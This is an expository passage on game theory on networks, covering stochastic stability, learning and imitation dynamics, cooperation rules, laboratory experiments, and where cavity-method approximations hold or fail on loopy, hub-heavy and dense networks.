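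On a network where everyone has K neighbours and the same threshold, V is 0 when everyone plays 0 and NK(1/2 − θ) when everyone plays 1. Full coordination on 1 therefore has the higher potential if θ is below 1/2. For K = 4, the cascade condition requires θ to be at most 1/4. If θ is between 1/4 and 1/2, a small disturbance of the all-0 equilibrium dies out, even though the all-1 equilibrium is the stochastically stable one.

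Reaching it may take far too long. Suppose K = 4 and θ = 0.35, and that n connected players without a loop between them switch to 1 while everyone else stays at 0. They have n − 1 links to one another, so

V = (n − 1) − 1.4n = −0.4n − 1.

The potential falls as players start switching to 1. It can return to 0 only when the players at 1 have at least 1.4 links per player among themselves. In a locally tree-like network, only a sizeable share of the population can be that connected, so play must first pass through profiles whose potential is below 0 by an amount proportional to N. When β is large, the expected waiting time therefore grows exponentially with N.

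On a ring with the same θ, by contrast, n adjacent players at 1 have a potential of (n − 1) − 0.7n = 0.3n − 1. This is −0.7 for one player and rises by 0.3 with each additional player, so two neighbouring mistakes can start a spread that crosses the whole ring. Stochastic stability gives the same prediction for both networks, but that prediction is useful within a realistic time only on the ring.

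An intermediate case arises when players' thresholds vary. Dall'Asta compares average thresholds of 0.32 and 0.45, with K = 4 and a standard deviation of 0.1. At 0.32, most equilibria with few players at 1 have a lower potential than the lowest equilibrium, but some have a higher one. Logit play can move through those with higher potential and eventually escapes the lowest equilibrium, even on large networks. At 0.45, Dall'Asta finds no such route, and play can stay near the lowest equilibrium.

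Dall'Asta mentions a more basic objection to stochastic stability. If the rate of mistakes can depend on the current profile in any way, a suitable choice of rates can make any profile stochastically stable. The prediction therefore depends on the logit rule's assumption that mistakes are rarer when they lose the player more payoff.

### Players with opposing preferences

Noise has other effects when players prefer different actions. *Asymmetric games on networks* (Zimmaro, Galam and Javarone, 2024) studies two groups of players with different favourite actions. For each neighbour who takes the same action, a player earns 1 if that action is its favourite and S if it is not, where S is between 0 and 1.

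This game has a potential. More generally, let a(x, y) be what a player earns from one neighbour when it plays x and the neighbour plays y. Zimmaro and colleagues show that a potential exists if and only if

a(1,1) + a(0,0) − a(0,1) − a(1,0)

has the same value for every player. This quantity measures how much one neighbour's switch changes a player's incentive to act. Here it is 1 + S for both groups. With logit choices, the game is then equivalent to the random-field Ising model, a standard model of magnets in which neighbouring spins tend to align while an outside field pulls each spin in its own direction.

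Zimmaro and colleagues solve the model for a population in which everyone is linked to everyone else. They write r for the players' rationality, which is β multiplied by the average degree. For two groups of equal size and S = 0.6, their equations give these results:

| Rationality r | Share playing their group's favourite action |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 50% in both groups |
| 2 | About 60% in both groups |
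| 4 | About 97% in one group and 13% in the other |

At r = 2 the population is polarised, with each group leaning towards its own favourite. At r = 4 players respond so strongly to one another that most of one group adopts the other group's favourite, and chance determines which group's favourite prevails. Greater rationality can therefore reduce polarisation. In simulations on networks of 1,000 players with 30 neighbours each, polarisation at first rose with rationality. For some preference strengths it then fell, and in some of these cases it jumped again at still higher rationality.

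*Likelihood Equilibria in the Ising Game* (Leonidov, 2024) connects such models to Bayesian play by showing that the most likely average choices in the noisy game are the same as in a quantal response equilibrium. In this equilibrium, players make noisy choices based on correct expectations about others. For random networks, the result uses an annealed approximation, which replaces each actual link by its probability. This averaging removes the differences between actual neighbourhoods on which best responses depend, so the result does not contradict the mismatch that Dall'Asta found.

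### Learning from past play

Players may also take past rounds into account. In fictitious play, each player assumes that a neighbour will take action 1 as often as it has so far, and responds to these frequencies. Each player gives its initial beliefs as much weight as ε rounds of play. Dall'Asta finds the same kind of jump to full coordination as under best responses, but the critical starting density depends on ε. When ε is high, players learn slowly and are more likely to get trapped at low levels of coordination.

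In reinforcement learning, a player keeps a score for each action instead of forming beliefs about its neighbours. After each round, it multiplies each score by 1 − α and adds that action's payoff. It then chooses an action by the logit rule, with scores in place of payoffs. The parameter α is the rate of forgetting, and at α = 1 the player remembers only the latest payoffs.

Dall'Asta started this process with fewer than 1% of players at 1. When players respond sharply to their scores and forget slowly, they reach full coordination only if the average threshold is below roughly the value at which cascades become possible. Longer memories also make the transition slower. When players respond less sharply, averaging over only a few rounds before updating leaves noise that helps them escape low-coordination equilibria. Averaging over many rounds removes this noise, so players stay in those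 equilibria.

A simplified version shows the role of memory. If all players take action 1 with the same probability π and payoffs equal their expected values, learning comes to rest where

K(π − θ) = (α/β) ln(π/(1 − π)).

For K = 4 and θ = 0.35, this equation has a solution with little coordination only if α/β is below about 0.46. Above that value, players who begin near 0 move to the solution in which most take action 1. Forgetting and imprecise responses can therefore help a population coordinate, although they also prevent it from doing so perfectly.

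### Imitating successful neighbours

Imitation can sustain actions that no best-response player would choose. In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs and social networks*, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) study a game in which a cooperator gives each neighbour b and loses c each time. A defector gives nothing and loses nothing. Defecting is the best response whatever the neighbours do, so the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to defect.

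In their main model, a randomly chosen player gives up its action and copies a neighbour, with more successful neighbours slightly more likely to serve as the model. On a large network where everyone has k neighbours, this process favours cooperation if

b/c > k.

"Favours" means that a single cooperator among defectors has a better chance of eventually converting the whole population than it would if payoffs had no effect.

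The rule follows from how cooperators cluster. Because neighbours copy one another, a cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than a defector who competes with it to be copied. The extra neighbour gives it a benefit of b, while cooperating costs it ck. Cooperators therefore do better if b is greater than ck.

The derivation assumes that payoffs have only a weak effect on who copies whom, that the network is large and regular, and that it is enough to follow the actions of linked pairs. Taylor, Day and Wild (2007), in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph*, corrected the rule for finite populations of N players:

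b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

For k = 4, the required ratio is 4.26 with 100 players and 6 with 20. If players have links to half the population or more, no ratio is high enough.

If players also consider keeping their current action, the requirement rises to b/c > k + 2. The order of events also matters, because the process never favours cooperation if a successful player is chosen first and then replaces a random neighbour's action with its own. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, derived an exact condition for networks with unequal degrees. The average degree is not a reliable substitute for k on such networks. On a star, for instance, the average degree is below 2, but no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation.

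Imitation also changes the outcome of coordination games when θ is above 1/2. In that case, the all-1 equilibrium still has the highest total payoff, but the all-0 equilibrium has the higher potential and is less risky for a player unsure what others will do. According to Dall'Asta's survey of earlier work, noisy best responses on a ring lead to the less risky equilibrium, while some forms of imitation lead to the one with the higher payoff.

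### Experiments with people

Charness, Feri, Meléndez-Jiménez and Sutter (2014), in *Experimental Games on Networks*, ran laboratory experiments in which participants' actions were strategic substitutes in some treatments and strategic complements in others. Some participants knew the whole network, while others knew how many neighbours they had but not which of several possible networks they were in.

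When there was only one equilibrium, participants' choices were close to it, and they played equilibrium strategies especially often when they had only partial knowledge. The Bayesian model thus describes people who lack information about their neighbours fairly well, even though it is a poor approximation for simulated players who have that information. When there were several equilibria, participants tended towards those with a high total payoff, but often accepted a somewhat lower total to reduce their risk. Uncertainty about the network made it considerably harder to coordinate on an efficient equilibrium that required many people to act.

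According to Dall'Asta's survey of other coordination experiments, people reach the efficient equilibrium more often when everyone is linked to everyone else or when neighbours tend to be linked to each other, and less often on rings and grids. Well-connected participants often start the spread of an action, and coordination usually improves over repeated rounds. In some more recent experiments, people usually reach the efficient equilibrium and the network has little effect.

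Evidence on imitation comes from games in which defection is the best response. Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, varied the ratio b/c and the number of neighbours k. Cooperation stayed high and stable when b/c was greater than k. It declined when the ratio was lower or when participants received new neighbours at random each round.

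A much larger experiment found no effect of network structure on cooperation. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, had 1,229 people play at the same time, 625 on a grid with four neighbours each and 604 on a network with very unequal degrees. People cooperated more after a round in which they and many of their neighbours had cooperated, and took no account of their neighbours' payoffs. They therefore did not copy successful neighbours, the behaviour from which the b/c rule follows.

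## Where the tree approximation holds, and where it does not

The cavity method is exact on trees. On random networks, most of its results for games have been calculated rather than proved, and Dall'Asta calls the methods non-rigorous. For the best-shot game on random regular networks with K = 3, for example, one can prove by averaging over the ensemble that a typical network has at most about exp(0.262N) equilibria, but the claim that it has about that many depends on the cavity calculation.

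### What a proof needs

A proof usually combines two properties, the first of which is local convergence. A network converges locally to a random tree if, for every d, the probability of each possible pattern of links within distance d of a randomly chosen player approaches its probability in the tree as N grows. Random regular networks converge locally to the infinite tree in which everyone has K neighbours.

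Local convergence to a tree does not guarantee that the tree approximation holds, because very different networks can have the same limit. Suppose the players are split into two equal groups, and each player has three randomly chosen neighbours in the other group. This network converges to the same tree as an ordinary random regular network with K = 3. But it has a best-shot equilibrium in which everyone in one group contributes and no one in the other does, so the density of contributors is 1/2. On almost every ordinary random regular network with K = 3, the density cannot exceed 0.451.

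In that equilibrium, one player's action determines the actions of players arbitrarily far away. The second property, decay of correlations, rules this out. If the influence of other players' actions fades with distance, a player's probability of contributing depends almost entirely on the part of the network within some distance d. That part is almost always a tree, where the messages are exact, so the predicted density is correct.

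The entropy then follows from the densities, because the slope of φ(λ) is the density at tilt λ. Integrating the density over λ gives φ, as long as its value is known at one end. For independent sets that need not be maximal, a very negative tilt leaves only the empty set, so φ starts at zero. The best-shot game has no such simple starting point, because its equilibria with the fewest contributors are hard to count.

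For the best-shot game with K = 3 and no tilt, calculations suggest that correlations decay. Even if small changes to distant messages all have effects in the same direction, their total effect shrinks by about 13% with each link. A proof would have to cover every arrangement of distant actions, not only small changes around one solution.

### The largest independent set

The closest rigorous result to the best-shot game concerns its equilibrium with the most contributors, the largest independent set. In *Maximum independent sets on random regular graphs*, Jian Ding, Allan Sly and Nike Sun prove that its size on a random regular network is

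αN − c ln N,

give or take an amount that stays bounded as N grows. The constants α and c depend only on K, and α is the density that the one-step cavity formula predicts. The theorem holds for all K above some fixed value, which the researchers did not calculate.

The second-moment method fails when applied directly to independent sets. An independent set on a sparse network can be changed slightly in many separate places, so a network with one large set has exponentially many, and rare networks dominate the average number of sets. Ding and colleagues instead count clusters of sets. In each cluster, some players always contribute, some never do, and the rest form linked pairs in which either player can be the contributor. Every player who never contributes has at least two neighbours who always do, so no single swap can free that player to contribute. The second-moment method works for the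 number of clusters.

For K up to 19, *Improved replica bounds for the independence ratio of random regular graphs* gives slightly tighter upper bounds than the one-step formula. They show that belief propagation overestimates the maximum density by about 2%:

| Degree K | Belief propagation limit | Proven upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.458 | 0.4508 |
| 4 | 0.419 | 0.4111 |
| 5 | 0.387 | 0.3792 |
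| 10 | 0.287 | 0.2811 |

For K = 3, the best rigorous lower bound listed there is 0.4361, and a computer-assisted estimate raises it to 0.4453. The best lower bounds at low degrees come from local algorithms, in which each player decides by looking only a fixed distance into the network. Mustazee Rahman and Bálint Virág proved that for large K such algorithms reach only half the maximum density. When K is large, players therefore cannot form the largest independent sets using only nearby information.

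### A theorem for games with one equilibrium

In *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs*, Neuman and Tuschmann (2026) prove decay of correlations and convergence for a different class of games, in which actions are continuous and a player's payoff depends on its own action, its neighbours' average action and an individual taste. The game may be played once or over time.

Their main condition is that players respond only partially to their neighbours. Let γ measure how sharply the payoff curves downwards in a player's own action, and let ℓ measure how strongly the neighbours' average affects the marginal payoff. The condition is

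κ = ℓ/γ < 1.

A change in the neighbours' average then changes the best response by at most κ times that amount. In the simplest case, the best response is the player's taste plus κ times the neighbours' average. If everyone has K neighbours, this simplest case is the earlier game of complements with δ = κ/K, and κ < 1 is the same condition as δμ < 1.

Under this condition, every network in which each player has finitely many neighbours has exactly one equilibrium, even if the network is infinite. If all players start at 0 and repeatedly best-respond, the largest gap between any player's action and their equilibrium action shrinks by at least a factor of κ per round. After d rounds, a player's action depends only on the tastes of players fewer than d links away, so more distant tastes can affect that player's equilibrium action only through the remaining gap.

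If tastes are independent, the correlation between two players' actions therefore fades exponentially with the distance between them. For players D links apart, the bound on this correlation is proportional to κ^⌈D/2⌉, because their actions depend on separate groups of players until the rounds have covered about half the distance.

One can also approximate a player's equilibrium action by solving the game only for players within d links and setting all actions outside to 0. If no action exceeds 1 in absolute value, the error is at most 2κ^d. For an error of at most 0.01, κ = 0.5 requires d = 8, which covers 766 players on a tree with K = 3. With κ = 0.9, it requires d = 51, which on the same tree would cover more players than any real network has. A guarantee of exponential decay is therefore useful only when κ is well below 1.

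Neuman and Tuschmann prove that if a sequence of networks, together with the players' tastes, converges locally, so do the equilibrium actions. The distribution of actions on a large network approaches the distribution on the limiting random tree, as a cavity calculation assumes.

This theorem does not cover the best-shot or threshold games. One neighbour's switch can move a player's best response in those games from 0 to 1, and a player's surroundings often do not determine the action because many equilibria exist. The randomness in Neuman and Tuschmann's games comes only from tastes and the network, while the cavity count also draws one equilibrium at random from exponentially many. Their result shows how local convergence and decay of correlations can be combined, but it does not prove an entropy curve, since their games always have exactly one equilibrium.

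### Hubs

When one player switches action in the best-shot game, only players within two links change theirs in response. On a locally tree-like network, a random player has on average z neighbours and ⟨k²⟩ − z players at distance two, where ⟨k²⟩ is the mean squared degree. On average, therefore, ⟨k²⟩ other players are within two links.

This number can grow without limit while the average degree barely changes. Suppose P(k) is proportional to k^(−2.5), so that a few players are hubs with very many neighbours:

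| Largest degree | Average degree | Players within two links | Expected triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 14 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 46 | 2,100 |

For any power-law degree distribution k^(−γ) with γ below 3, the second moment diverges as the network grows, because larger networks have larger hubs. Dall'Asta and colleagues conclude that one switch can then rearrange a number of players proportional to N.

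The star is the extreme case, since every player's action changes when a leaf starts contributing in place of the centre. Belief propagation still correctly counts two equilibria, because a star is a tree.

Hubs also make short loops more common. The expected number of triangles in the configuration model is the cube of the average excess degree, divided by 6, and the average excess degree grows with the second moment of the degree distribution.

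In the threshold coordination game, unequal degrees increase the number of equilibria. Dall'Asta compared two kinds of network with hubs to Erdős–Rényi networks of the same size and average degree, with θ = 0.3 and about 10,000 players. One kind was grown by linking new players preferentially to well-connected ones, and the other had a power-law degree distribution with γ = 2.8. On both kinds of network with hubs, the equilibria short of full coordination had higher entropy and covered a wider range of densities. Dall'Asta attributes this to the larger share of low-degree players, who are most likely to take action 1 in these equilibria.

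### Short loops

Suppose players A, B and C are all linked. The cavity equation for C multiplies the messages from A and B as if removing C had disconnected them. But A and B are still neighbours, so B's message already reflects A's behaviour. A's influence on C is therefore counted twice, once directly and once through B.

Rings show how the error depends on the length of the loop. For the best-shot game on a ring of N players, the K = 2 cavity equations give an estimate of 1.3247^N equilibria:

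| Players in the ring | Actual equilibria | Cavity estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 5 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 17 | 16.6 |
| 20 | 277 | 277.0 |

On the triangle, the equations also predict that 41% of players contribute, but exactly one in three does. On the ring of 20, a player's influence has almost disappeared by the time it travels around the ring and back to that player.

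Social networks tend to have many triangles. The 2022 review *Message passing methods on complex networks* warns that the standard equations give poor approximations on such networks, and that the messages may cycle or change chaotically instead of settling.

One remedy is to treat the players in a short loop as a group. For the earlier network of two triangles joined by the link between C and D, ordinary belief propagation estimates about 5.2 best-shot equilibria, but the network has eight. Treating each triangle as a unit, as in the count by hand, gives the correct total.

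The same idea works on a large network. Suppose every player belongs to two triangles, and the triangles themselves are connected in a locally tree-like way. Let p_c, p_s and p_n be the probabilities that a player contributes, is served or needs a contributor when one of its two triangles is absent. With no tilt, the equations become

p_c = (1 − p_c)²/z, p_s = 2p_c(1 − p_c)/z, p_n = p_s²/z,

where z makes them add up to 1. The player's two neighbours in the remaining triangle both free ride in the first case. In the second, exactly one contributes. In the third, both free ride and are served by their other triangles.

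Everyone has four neighbours, so ordinary belief propagation gives the same answer as for a random regular network with K = 4:

| | Ordinary belief propagation | Triangles as groups |
|---|---|---|
| Typical density of contributors | 0.311 | 0.279 |
| Entropy | 0.248 | 0.269 |
| Equilibria with 100 players | About 6 × 10^10 | About 5 × 10^11 |

The error is worse at high densities. Each triangle can have at most one contributor, and each contributor belongs to two of the 2N/3 triangles, so the density cannot exceed 1/3, but ordinary belief propagation predicts equilibria with densities up to 0.419.

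Real networks rarely divide so neatly into triangles. *Message passing on networks with loops* (2019) notes that earlier methods, which added small corrections to the ordinary equations, suit only networks with a few short loops. Newer methods give each player its own group, made up of its neighbours and the short loops that pass through it. They select these loops using primitive cycles, which have at least one link that is not part of any shorter loop through the same player. The calculation handles each group as a whole and passes messages only from outside it. Larger groups capture more loops but require more computation.

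In *Belief propagation for networks with loops*, Kirkley, Cantwell and Newman (2020) derived belief propagation equations that account for loops. The equations apply to general probability models and include a formula for the entropy. Tests on the Ising model showed large improvements over standard belief propagation on real and artificial networks. A version for games would also need to track each player's best-response condition.

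Clustering does not always cause large errors. Melnik, Hackett and colleagues (2010) found in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Tree-Based Theory for Networks with Clustering* that tree-based predictions for several dynamical processes were extremely accurate on some highly clustered real networks. The predictions worked when the average distance between players was close to that of a random network with few triangles and the same correlations between neighbours' degrees. A ring of 1,000 players, each linked to the nearest two on either side, does not meet this condition because its average distance is about 125 links, compared with about six on a random regular network with K = 4.

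### Dense networks

If the number of neighbours grows in proportion to N, the network is no longer locally tree-like, because a player's neighbours have many links to one another. But when payoffs depend on the neighbours' average or total effort, the problem becomes easier, because each link matters less.

Parise and Ozdaglar describe such networks by a graphon, a function W(x, y) that gives the probability of a link between players of types x and y, where types are numbers between 0 and 1. In a graphon game, a continuum of players respond to averages weighted by W. If a player's best response is β plus α times the sum of its neighbours' efforts divided by N, the equilibrium effort s(x) satisfies

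s(x) = β + α ∫ W(x, y) s(y) dy.

This equation replaces the cavity equations. It has exactly one solution if α times the largest eigenvalue of W is below 1, which parallels the condition δμ < 1 on a finite network.

The earlier example of students in two groups, with shares of 3/4 and 1/4 and friendship probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, reduces to two equations. With α = 0.8 and β = 1, the efforts s₁ in the larger group and s₂ in the smaller one satisfy

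s₁ = 1 + 0.8(0.75 × 0.8 s₁ + 0.25 × 0.1 s₂),

s₂ = 1 + 0.8(0.75 × 0.1 s₁ + 0.25 × 0.8 s₂).

The solution is s₁ ≈ 1.97 and s₂ ≈ 1.33. The largest eigenvalue of W is about 0.60. Multiplying it by α gives 0.48, so the equilibrium is unique.

One extra friend from the larger group directly raises a student's effort by about 0.1 in a class of 16, but by only 0.006 in a school of 250. Chance differences in who is friends with whom typically change the effort of a student in the smaller group by about 0.12 in the class and 0.03 in the school. Effort differs by 0.64 between the groups, so in the school a student's group predicts effort well even without a list of friends.

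Parise and Ozdaglar prove that when N is large, the equilibrium on a network drawn from the graphon W is close to the graphon equilibrium with high probability. The graphon equilibrium is also approximately a Bayesian equilibrium for players who know W but not the actual network. So on dense networks, players barely change their choices when they learn who their neighbours are, but on sparse networks the Bayesian predictions for coordination games were poor.

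A graphon cannot describe the sparse ensembles. When the average degree z stays fixed as the number of nodes N grows, the probability of a link is z/N, which tends to zero, so the limiting graphon is zero for every z.

The method also requires that no single neighbour have a large effect. In the games that Yau studies, for example, each neighbour's effect on a player's payoff is at most a constant divided by the average degree. The best-shot game violates this condition at any density, because one contributing neighbour is always enough. On an Erdős–Rényi network with 1,000 players and p = 1/2, the earlier formula gives an average of more than one equilibrium only for contributor counts from 6 to 15. As N grows, the contributors' share of the population tends to zero, so a model that tracked only this share would predict that nobody provides the good, although everyone has access to it.

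### Networks that are not random draws

A natural objection is that a real social network is a single network shaped by geography, families and workplaces, not a draw from any of these ensembles. Even if its degrees match those of a configuration model, its pattern of links may differ from the model's.

The cavity equations can also be written for an individual network rather than an ensemble, however. Dall'Asta does this both alone and with colleagues, using the actual links and, in the coordination game, each player's own threshold. This removes the assumption that the links are random, but not the assumption that a player's neighbours are independent once the player is removed.

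*Network cloning unfolds the effect of clustering on dynamical processes* (2014) reports that theories that use a network's actual links are generally more accurate than those that use only its degrees, but are still inexact when there are short loops. It draws on processes such as epidemics. The tests by Melnik and colleagues also concern dynamical processes, and those by Kirkley and colleagues concern the Ising model, so they give only indirect evidence about the number of equilibria. Dall'Asta expects most of the results for coordination games to hold qualitatively on more general networks.

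For dense networks, the corresponding problem is that nobody knows the graphon W. Parise and Ozdaglar show that a planner who knows W but not the actual links can design policies, such as incentives for particular groups, that on large networks work almost as well as the best possible ones. *Low-Rank Graphon Estimation* (2025) extends this to a planner who must estimate W from a single observed network.
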